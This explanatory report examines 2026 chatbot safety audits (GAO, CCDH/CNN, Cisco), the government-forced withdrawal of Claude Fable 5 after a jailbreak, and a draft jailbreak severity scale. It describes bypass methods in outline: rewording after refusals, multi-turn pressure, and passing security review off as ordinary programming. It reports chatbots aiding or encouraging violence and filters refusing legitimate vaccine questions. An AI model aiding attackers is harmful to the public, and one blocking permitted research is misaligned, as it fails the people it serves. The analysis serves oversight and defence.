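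In its letter, OpenAI also said it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy, as Brinsa reports. This count and GAO's finding can both be right, because OpenAI judged responses one at a time, while GAO judged what a person could do with all of them together. A plan can consist mostly of answers that are acceptable individually, plus a few that are not. Anthropic had a similar problem with its classifiers, which missed some harmful exchanges because they checked prompts and answers separately.

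The same difference underlies a disagreement over how to describe the result. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, told reporters that the safeguards "failed", according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the press coverage. The written report says that the safeguards triggered and the investigators then got past them. The refusals blocked individual requests, but the investigators still obtained a plan.

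### The CCDH and CNN test

CCDH and CNN published the other undercover test in March 2026. The testers made their purpose obvious, so Anthropic's point about misrepresented purposes does not apply. Researchers posed as two 13-year-old boys, one in the United States and one in Ireland, and put 18 scenarios to ten chatbots. The scenarios included school shootings, assassinations and the bombing of religious buildings. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika.

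The testers put racist and antisemitic hints in their messages, or used the language of "incels", an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. After signalling that they were planning violence, they asked about places to target and weapons to use. About 75% of the 720 responses they collected gave help that an attacker could act on.

These were ordinary failures rather than jailbreaks, because the users disguised nothing and gave the chatbots ample reason to refuse. The test shows how a product treats a troubled teenager who doesn't know how to jailbreak it, but not much about how it would withstand a skilled attacker. Claude did comparatively well in this test, but it was also one of the four platforms from which GAO obtained a plan.

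ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while only Claude and My AI refused more than half the time. If each chatbot gave the same number of responses, the other eight helped in more than 80% of theirs on average. Claude was also the only one that consistently tried to talk users out of violence, doing so in 76% of responses and often giving the number of a crisis line.

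A count of helpful answers doesn't measure the tone of the conversation, which could matter a great deal to a 13-year-old. Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, a blog post that reproduces part of the study, says that Character.AI encouraged users to carry out violence in seven cases. DeepSeek ended one answer with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", which one news report on the study used in its headline.

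OpenAI objected to the study's method, and several of the companies later changed their products. The scoring is open to reasonable criticism, because a measure of "actionable" help may count the address of a public building along with much more dangerous advice. Such an address can be useful to an attacker, but anyone can look it up. Perplexity is an AI search engine, and a conventional search engine would presumably also have returned something useful for nearly every question about a location.

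The objection explains less about the differences between products. All ten chatbots received the same scenarios, and any public address was as public for Claude as for Meta AI. A chatbot can also detect that the person asking for the address has just expressed a wish to kill someone, which a single web search usually cannot. A developer could train its chatbot to refuse in that situation even when the information is public, and the results suggest that some developers had done more of this than others.

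### Cisco's test of longer conversations

In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco researchers Conley and Chang (2026) tested how much protection models lose when an attacker can continue the conversation. They studied 15 models whose trained parameters are not public, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total across the models, in which the attacker could adapt, for example by rewording a request after a refusal.

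Single prompts succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks over several turns between 8% and 88%. The order of the models changed too:

| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally safe in the first column, but attackers who could adapt succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. A buyer or regulator who saw only single-prompt scores would miss this difference. Conley and Chang want developers to publish success rates for each type of attack with every release. They also want developers to review by hand any model whose two scores differ by more than 15 percentage points, which was true of eight of the 15 models.

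Turning on reasoning had one of the largest effects, lowering the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by 45 percentage points. A company that turns reasoning off to save time or money could therefore weaken a product's safeguards without users knowing.

Some of the gap between the two columns may come from the test itself. Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in conversation than in single prompts, and for Nova Lite the attack success rate fell by 35 points. Extra turns should not make an attacker's task harder, since the attacker can always stop after the first. The two sets of attacks probably differed in difficulty, subject or scoring, which could also explain part of the rise for Gemini and GPT-5.4.

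The figures also cover a much wider range of subjects than weapons. In single-prompt tests, the models were weakest on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The headline of The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* links the 88% to biological weapons, although it is the rate for one model across all topics. The article also cites a more relevant result from the Wall Street Journal, that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. This shows that such information can be obtained, but no success rate is given.

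Conley and Chang tested models without the filters and instructions that surround them in a finished product. This leaves out an important part of Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences, because both companies rely on classifiers for the most dangerous subjects. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the paper's argument that, if no model is safe on its own, protection has to come from outside it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the findings feed into Cisco's AI Defense, which offers such protection. This interest does not make the results wrong, and Anthropic and OpenAI have also added outside layers for much the same reason.

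### Researchers whom the safeguards blocked

While outside testers were finding that chatbots refused too little, some health researchers complained of the opposite. During an outbreak of hantavirus, a disease people usually catch from rodents, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about pathogens, according to The Next Web's summary of the Wall Street Journal report. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a forum user called pell described asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The system paused the chat, displayed a notice that the filters "occasionally pause normal, safe chats", and offered to continue with Sonnet 4, an older model.

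A second-hand report and a forum post are too little evidence to establish how often this happens, but they do show that it affects people with legitimate questions. A request about how a virus infects people can come from someone designing a vaccine as easily as from someone planning an attack. An outbreak makes the problem worse because legitimate questions about one dangerous pathogen become common and urgent.

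GAO, CCDH and Cisco scored only responses to harmful requests, so a chatbot that refused everything would have got a perfect result in all three tests. A company could therefore improve its results in the next round by tightening its filters, even if they then blocked legitimate requests from doctors and researchers. SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra avoided this problem by reporting both wrongly and correctly refused requests. An outside audit could do the same by adding harmless questions from the same fields, such as a request for help with a vaccine or with protecting a substation.

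### What each test can support

The tests differ most in the number of trials and in what counted as a success.

| Test | What it tested | Sample | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 4 public chatbots, results anonymous | One covert test of each | A plan a person could probably carry out |
| CCDH and CNN | 10 public chatbots, named | 720 responses | A response with actionable help |
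| Conley and Chang | 15 models without product filters, named | 6,986 multi-turn attacks | An attack that reached its aim |

GAO had the smallest sample and the most demanding check. One success proves that an investigator using common techniques could get past a platform's safeguards, but it is not enough to estimate how often that would happen, and GAO states that its sample was not statistically significant. If such attempts succeeded 47% of the time, four out of four would succeed in about one in 20 such experiments (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, GAO's result is therefore compatible with any true success rate from about 47% to 100%. For a single platform, the range is 5% to 100%.

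If CCDH and CNN divided their responses evenly, they collected about 72 per chatbot. That gives a margin of error of up to 12 percentage points, or more if several responses came from the same conversation. The difference between Perplexity and Meta AI is about two responses and means little, but the difference between Meta AI and Claude is far too large to be chance. The 75% average is less informative because it weights all ten products equally, regardless of how many people use them.

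Cisco's sample works out at roughly 470 multi-turn attacks per model, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points for a model such as Claude Opus 4.5. But the attacks came from only about 97 conversations per model, and attacks within one conversation may succeed or fail together, so the margin could be twice as wide. The three-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest attack success rate at 7.89%, may therefore be due to chance.

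None of the tests compared chatbots with a search engine, so none measured capability gain, the help a chatbot adds to what people could already find. Measuring it would require two groups of similar people with the same task and time limit, one using a chatbot and the other only a search engine. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which group had written them. If 30% of the search group and 60% of the chatbot group produced a viable plan, a study would need about 42 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. GAO's four tests had no search group. Its claim that chatbots can reduce weeks of work to hours is plausible, but a trial of this kind might find that they save much less time on some tasks and more on others.

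Testing under a false identity also has limits. A new account has no history for a company's monitoring to examine, and an investigator who faces no risk of arrest may persist where a real attacker would give up. These tests also cannot show how many people actually try to misuse chatbots; only the companies' records can. According to The Next Web, hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI improved the model, and experts who read some of the conversations found the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts. Police and courts have since handled cases in which people accused of real attacks had used chatbots.

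### Months between test and publication

GAO tested the platforms in the spring and published the results in mid-November, about seven months later and a month after the date on the report. In those seven months, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. When the results came out, Google could correctly reply that they concerned earlier models.

Attackers can act before an audit is published. In an earlier briefing on malicious uses of AI, GAO mentioned researchers who claimed to have got past a new system's safeguards one day after its release. If a careful audit takes seven months, it will always describe a product that the company has since changed, and users of the newest version will have no independent evidence about it.

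The delay also leaves the companies' assurances untested. They told GAO that they had strengthened their safeguards since the spring. This may well be true, but neither GAO nor anyone else has repeated the tests on the new versions. Brinsa also objects that the companies' promises are no substitute for repeating the tests. Hassan, who takes over as chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027, plans to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks and could ask for the tests to be repeated.

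GAO shared its findings with companies that asked for them, so those companies could have trained their models to refuse the specific requests it tested. To be informative, a rerun would need new scenarios of similar difficulty, several investigators per platform and the same 24-hour limit. If the investigators then took 20 hours where they had once taken fewer than 12, or ran out of time, that would be evidence of better safeguards in the products people use.

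## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5, three days after its release, because researchers at Amazon had got past one of its safeguards. The government used export controls, which according to CNAS it had never before used to restrict an AI model. Officials acted within a day of hearing about the jailbreak, before anyone had settled how serious it was. GAO, by contrast, took about seven months to publish its test results.

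### Two versions of one model

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. According to the launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), only the safeguards differ. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and gave Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for companies that defend important software and infrastructure. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. A jailbreak that fully removed Fable 5's safeguards would therefore give anyone with an account abilities that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release.

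Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Before the launch, attackers in a bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. An outside tester sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, some disguised with 30 publicly known techniques, and it complied with none. But Anthropic wrote that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Officials therefore had reason to think that skilled attackers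 could break the safeguards, regardless of what Amazon's researchers had done.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June about a jailbreak that it considered a threat to national security, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent by phone, and that the administration then told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the Financial Times heard a different version, in which Jassy raised broader concerns about frontier models.

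Accounts of Friday 12 June also conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models, with no details of the threat. Another source said Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection.

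The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted reports that the heads of Anthropic's red-teaming and safeguards teams were meeting Commerce officials in Washington on Monday 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), but Fable 5 stayed offline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*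 reports that the approved organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure in the United States.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

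### Why a rule about foreign nationals shut out every user

US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Commerce applied this idea to the two models, so the order covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as one in Paris. It also covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

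Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people register for such a service with little more than an email address and are not asked their nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have worked either, because users can easily disguise their location and many foreign nationals live in the United States.

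Many people also use a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned business customers that an office tool or automated agent may send users' requests to Anthropic. Anthropic would therefore have needed to know the nationality of people who had never opened an account with it.

Even a very good check would have left the company exposed to penalties. If 100 million foreign nationals had tried to use the model and a check had stopped 99.9% of them, 100,000 would still have gained access. Turning the model off for everyone was the only way to comply that evening.

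Lutnick apparently intended this result. According to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted by thezvi, people familiar with a call that evening said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick the order meant the company could not keep the model available, and that Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The partial return on 26 June avoided the nationality problem because Lutnick approved whole organisations, including their foreign employees.

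### What the Amazon researchers had found

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read the report. The researchers gave several models open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review, but it helped when they presented the work as ordinary programming. They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether a repair works.

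Moussouris considers this routine defensive work. Anthropic largely agrees, though it acknowledges that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Such code can be part of defensive work, because programmers often test a repair by attacking the flaw and checking that the attack now fails. An attacker can also use the same code against a target that has not yet installed the repair.

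Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. On this evidence, the capability gain was close to zero, because an attacker could have got the same help from a product that was still on sale.

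But the test tasks were too easy to show how much the technique could do. If even Haiku 4.5 can complete a task, Fable 5 cannot show any advantage on it, with or without safeguards. The technique might still have allowed Fable 5 to find difficult flaws that weaker models miss. Thezvi, who strongly criticised the directive, makes this objection by comparing the case to a bear that gets out of its cage and only eats flowers, which still leaves the keeper with a problem with the cage.

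Thezvi also proposes a test to settle the matter. Researchers would take real, unrepaired code with a flaw that Mythos could exploit but the weaker models could not. They would ask people who did not know where the flaw was to find and exploit it, some using Fable 5 with Amazon's technique and others using Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. If the Fable 5 group did no better, the jailbreak would have added nothing important. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

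### A refusal or a misunderstanding

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, published the administration's account on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises it. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards that separated Fable 5 from Mythos's hacking abilities. Officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. The government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Sacks also accused the company of inconsistency, because it claimed to put safety first and had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

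A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

Anthropic gave a very different account that day, writing that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. It argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to every company. Anthropic complied with the order but called it a misunderstanding.

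Both sides may be right about the refusal. Anthropic kept the model online after officials asked it to act, and no one disputes that it considered the finding minor. But if its source is right about the 90 minutes, the company had no real chance to fix the model that afternoon, so the demand to fix or withdraw it was in practice a demand to withdraw it. Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier in about two weeks, while working with the government and Amazon.

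The news site Semafor reported that officials had acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic said the officials had not mentioned this when discussing the jailbreak with the company. thezvi cites reporting in The Verge that connects the suspicion to a brief incident some weeks earlier.

Anthropic was already in conflict with the government. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and the company was challenging the label in court. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new controls. Sacks, however, insisted that the earlier disputes had nothing to do with them. Hegseth's reaction made the officials' safety argument harder to believe, though it does not prove that they wanted revenge.

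### The security executives' letter

On 14 June a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. According to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, the letter soon had 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of corporate security. The signers included security executives at Zoom and Adobe and a former chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency.

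The signers argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the jailbreak had only allowed code review, which defenders need. Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, so defenders had little time to repair old software before attackers had similar tools. They accepted that the government may regulate AI, but wanted rules based on scientific evidence and a democratic process.

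The signatures are strong evidence of how the controls hindered defenders, which the signers knew from their own work. They are weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris writes that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report. The letter also had critics within the profession. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the controls, accused some signers of playing down abilities they had earlier called a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway.

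### The demand for a model without jailbreaks

At first it was unclear what fix would satisfy the government. In mid-June Axios reported that one option was to ensure nobody could jailbreak Anthropic's models, but noted that this might be impossible. Willison, who quotes the report, took it as a bad sign for Fable 5's return. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that Anthropic could more easily satisfy officials by changing its attitude so that they no longer felt dismissed.

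In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the political scientist Andrew Reddie (2026) argued that a model nobody can jailbreak is unattainable in practice, and warned that requiring one might rule out useful frontier models altogether. He recommended layers of defence that make misuse harder. CNAS likewise advised officials to ask how much risk a given jailbreak creates, since every model can be jailbroken.

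Moussouris objected to this repair on different grounds. In her view, finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix are the most valuable things an AI model can do for defenders. A developer cannot remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. Her objection would hold even if perfect safeguards were possible, because they would still need a rule for requests that help attackers and defenders equally.

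Lutnick did not insist on perfection in the end. When the controls ended, Anthropic still expected people to find more jailbreaks.

### The new classifier and the safety margin

Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, not to variations designed to get past the classifier.

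The classifier widened the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution. Anthropic also blocks requests that could serve either attack or defence, and clearly dangerous ones, such as requests to build a chain of exploits.

Suppose a classifier rates each request from 0 to 100, and clearly dangerous requests score 70 or more. If it blocks only scores of 70 and above, a disguise that lowers scores by 20 points lets through a request rated 80. If it blocks scores of 40 and above, the same disguise lowers that request's score to 60, so it is still blocked. The disguise then helps only with requests rated between 40 and 60, few of which could do much damage. Anthropic says the requests that the Amazon technique got through were of this kind.

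People whose honest requests score between 40 and 70 are worse off. Anthropic did not say how many more false positives the new classifier causes, but promised to refine it over time.

When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic's tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, so an attacker loses very little on the tasks in Amazon's report. The classifier is useful only if the technique would also have worked on harder tasks, where Fable 5 can do more than Opus 4.8. Anthropic denied that the technique had exposed any such ability. If that is correct, the repair did more to end the dispute than to reduce the risk.

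Researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led their secretary, Lutnick, to act. Anthropic is the only source for their view, and it had an interest in reporting it favourably. A strong safeguard can also have a serious gap, so CAISI's praise does not by itself prove Lutnick wrong.

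### What Anthropic promised the government

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic had agreed to three things, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The company would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic published a more detailed set of commitments on 30 June:

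- Before release, designated government partners will get expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They can test both the models and their safeguards, with help from Anthropic's technical staff.
- When Anthropic finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also share its reports on malicious users before publishing them.
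- Dedicated teams will work with the government on AI security research, and Anthropic will provide a significant amount of computing power.
- Anthropic will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic said it was setting up a bounty programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

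The promise to share new safeguards for testing is the most useful of these for judging whether defences keep up, because outsiders could then check each repair. But Anthropic set no deadlines and did not define "significant" or "quickly", so it would be hard to show that it had broken its promises. It made them voluntarily, after nearly three weeks without its best product. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments, which gives them some force, but it is unclear what would count as a failure.

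### How well the directive worked as oversight

The directive's greatest strength was its speed. The formal order came less than a day after Amazon's call, and users lost the model about five hours later. Few other forms of oversight could stop a dangerous product so quickly. However, the government had taken part in testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. If officials had doubts about the safeguards, raising them before 9 June would have spared customers the disruption.

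The legal basis was much weaker. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreign nationals from all countries.

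Harvard Law Review also doubts that using a chatbot is an export at all. A deemed export requires the release of technology, and a chatbot user never sees the model's parameters or source code. Commerce had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules and stated that potential access to technology is not a release. The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities into its own by asking it enough questions, a process called distillation. But the rules on deemed exports exclude finished software, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it, and distillation is similar.

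Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic and calls the authority plausible. Some of the model's answers might count as technology if they helped someone develop hacking tools that the rules already cover. A ban on all foreign access would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters could stop those answers, which was the question in dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Its members evidently thought existing law did not clearly cover remote access.

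The government disclosed very little evidence. Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, which became public only when Bloomberg obtained it. On 18 June two members of Congress from each party sent Lutnick twelve questions in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the controls. Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5 on the deadline they had set, but Axios still found it unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

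The response also looks disproportionate to the evidence now public. Other models that could reproduce Amazon's results stayed on sale. An official told Axios that those models did not reach the level Mythos had set, but neither did Amazon's demonstration. Including Mythos 5 is particularly hard to justify because its approved users already had it without the cyber safeguards and did not need a jailbreak. Those users lost a defensive tool for two weeks. Foreign researchers at Anthropic lost access to the models they might have helped to repair, and the US refused a British request for an exemption, according to reports that thezvi collected.

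Officials had less drastic options. CNAS lists several, from patching a single jailbreak to limiting access to users with verified identities, and recommends cutting off the public only when the risk is high. Anthropic could perhaps have temporarily sent every request involving code to Opus 4.8. Programmers would have lost Fable 5's help, but it would have remained available for other work.

Anthropic had no quick and independent way to appeal. It could sue, or apply for licences from the department that had imposed the controls. Thezvi, who is not a lawyer, thought Anthropic would probably win in court but might struggle to get a judge to consider the merits. Thezvi also thought a lawsuit could end the chance of a settlement.

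A customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued instead, asking a federal court in Washington on 23 June to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The court therefore never decided whether access to a chatbot is an export, and Commerce could use the same argument again.

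Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds. Some critics went further and called the result a de facto licensing system.

### The case for acting first

Officials had a reasonable argument for suspending the model before they knew how serious the jailbreak was. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents suspension as the cautious choice because it stopped the possible export first and left the technical merits to be settled later. If the jailbreak had given the public Mythos's full abilities, attackers could have used it within hours to break into systems, and no later order could have undone the damage. Customers lose time and money during a suspension, but the government can reverse it.

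That Friday, officials also had to weigh an alarming report from a major technology company against assurances from a developer that would lose money by withdrawing its product, and they could not verify either in an afternoon. Anthropic itself had warned for months that models of this class were dangerous. Thezvi considers the jailbreak claim nonsense, but thinks that the White House needs the power to take a model offline in an emergency and that Anthropic should have complied while it argued its case. Amodei had written that month that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, though he wanted third-party assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions.

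The argument is strongest at the start and weakens as evidence comes in. Suppose officials saw a one-in-ten chance that the jailbreak was serious, and that a day of serious exposure would do 20 times as much harm as a day without the model. Leaving the model online would then do twice as much expected harm as suspending it (0.1 × 20 = 2), so a suspension would be justified. It would no longer be justified if the chance fell below one in 20. If tests cut the chance to one in a hundred, leaving the model online would do only a fifth as much expected harm as suspending it, and officials should restore access.

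This reasoning supports a suspension that would have expired after a few days unless officials produced evidence. Officials would have had time to compare Fable 5 with weaker models on difficult code, and Anthropic would have known the date by which the government had to make its case.

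## Rating and reporting jailbreaks

In June 2026 Anthropic called the Fable 5 jailbreak minor, while US officials treated it as a threat to national security. They had no common scale for comparing their judgements. In July Anthropic published a draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. But people who find jailbreaks need somewhere to report them before anyone else can rate them, and in mid-2026 most leading developers still had no proper channel for such reports.

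### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale applies to jailbreaks that help with hacking. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were four times as serious, for example, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

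To find the level, a grader scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | No gain over those tools | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single software flaw | Many different offensive tasks |
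| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

Capability gain reflects skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation reflects skill in using language models. A jailbreak that takes weeks of clever prompting but produces an attack few experts could write would score low for ease and high for gain. Unreliable output lowers the gain because the attacker still needs an expert to check it, for example to find the only two real flaws in a list of 50.

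The grader adds the four scores, and the total determines the provisional level. The highest totals fall in CJS-4, as IT Brief New Zealand reports. Adding makes sense on a scale where each level multiplies the seriousness. If the risk is roughly the product of four factors, its logarithm is a sum:

log(risk) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(discoverability)

Adding up the scores is misleading when a jailbreak gives an attacker no new capability. A well-known jailbreak that works instantly against many targets would score points on three axes even if every free scanner could do the same job. Anthropic therefore stops scoring when capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

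Otherwise a grader may use judgement to raise the level above the one set by the total, but never to lower it. Anthropic gives several possible reasons for raising it. A narrow or unreliable technique might still expose an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. The developer might have no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or the jailbreak might be much more dangerous when combined with others that have not been fixed.

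### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a free logging component used by a huge number of Java programs. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers take control of servers remotely. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw on different dates.

For December 2021, the example assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell. The jailbreak would therefore have given attackers a capability they could not get elsewhere, so the grader awards points for capability gain and goes on to the other axes. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, which could leave the total too low for such a dangerous flaw. The grader could correct this by raising the level.

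Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak gives attackers no added capability. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model did the same thing on both dates, but attackers now have other tools that do it too.

The jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal might also be rated CJS-0, since weaker models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. But the tasks in that report were easy, and Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot. A fair rating would therefore require trying to find such flaws with the jailbreak, and the draft does not make this a formal step.

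### The CNAS scheme and a standing government process

CNAS proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. They overlap with Anthropic's but cover every kind of dangerous request.

| CNAS axis | Range | Nearest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | One prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields | Breadth |
| Depth | A single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out itself | None |
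| Unlocks | Minor or already available capabilities, up to severe harms otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
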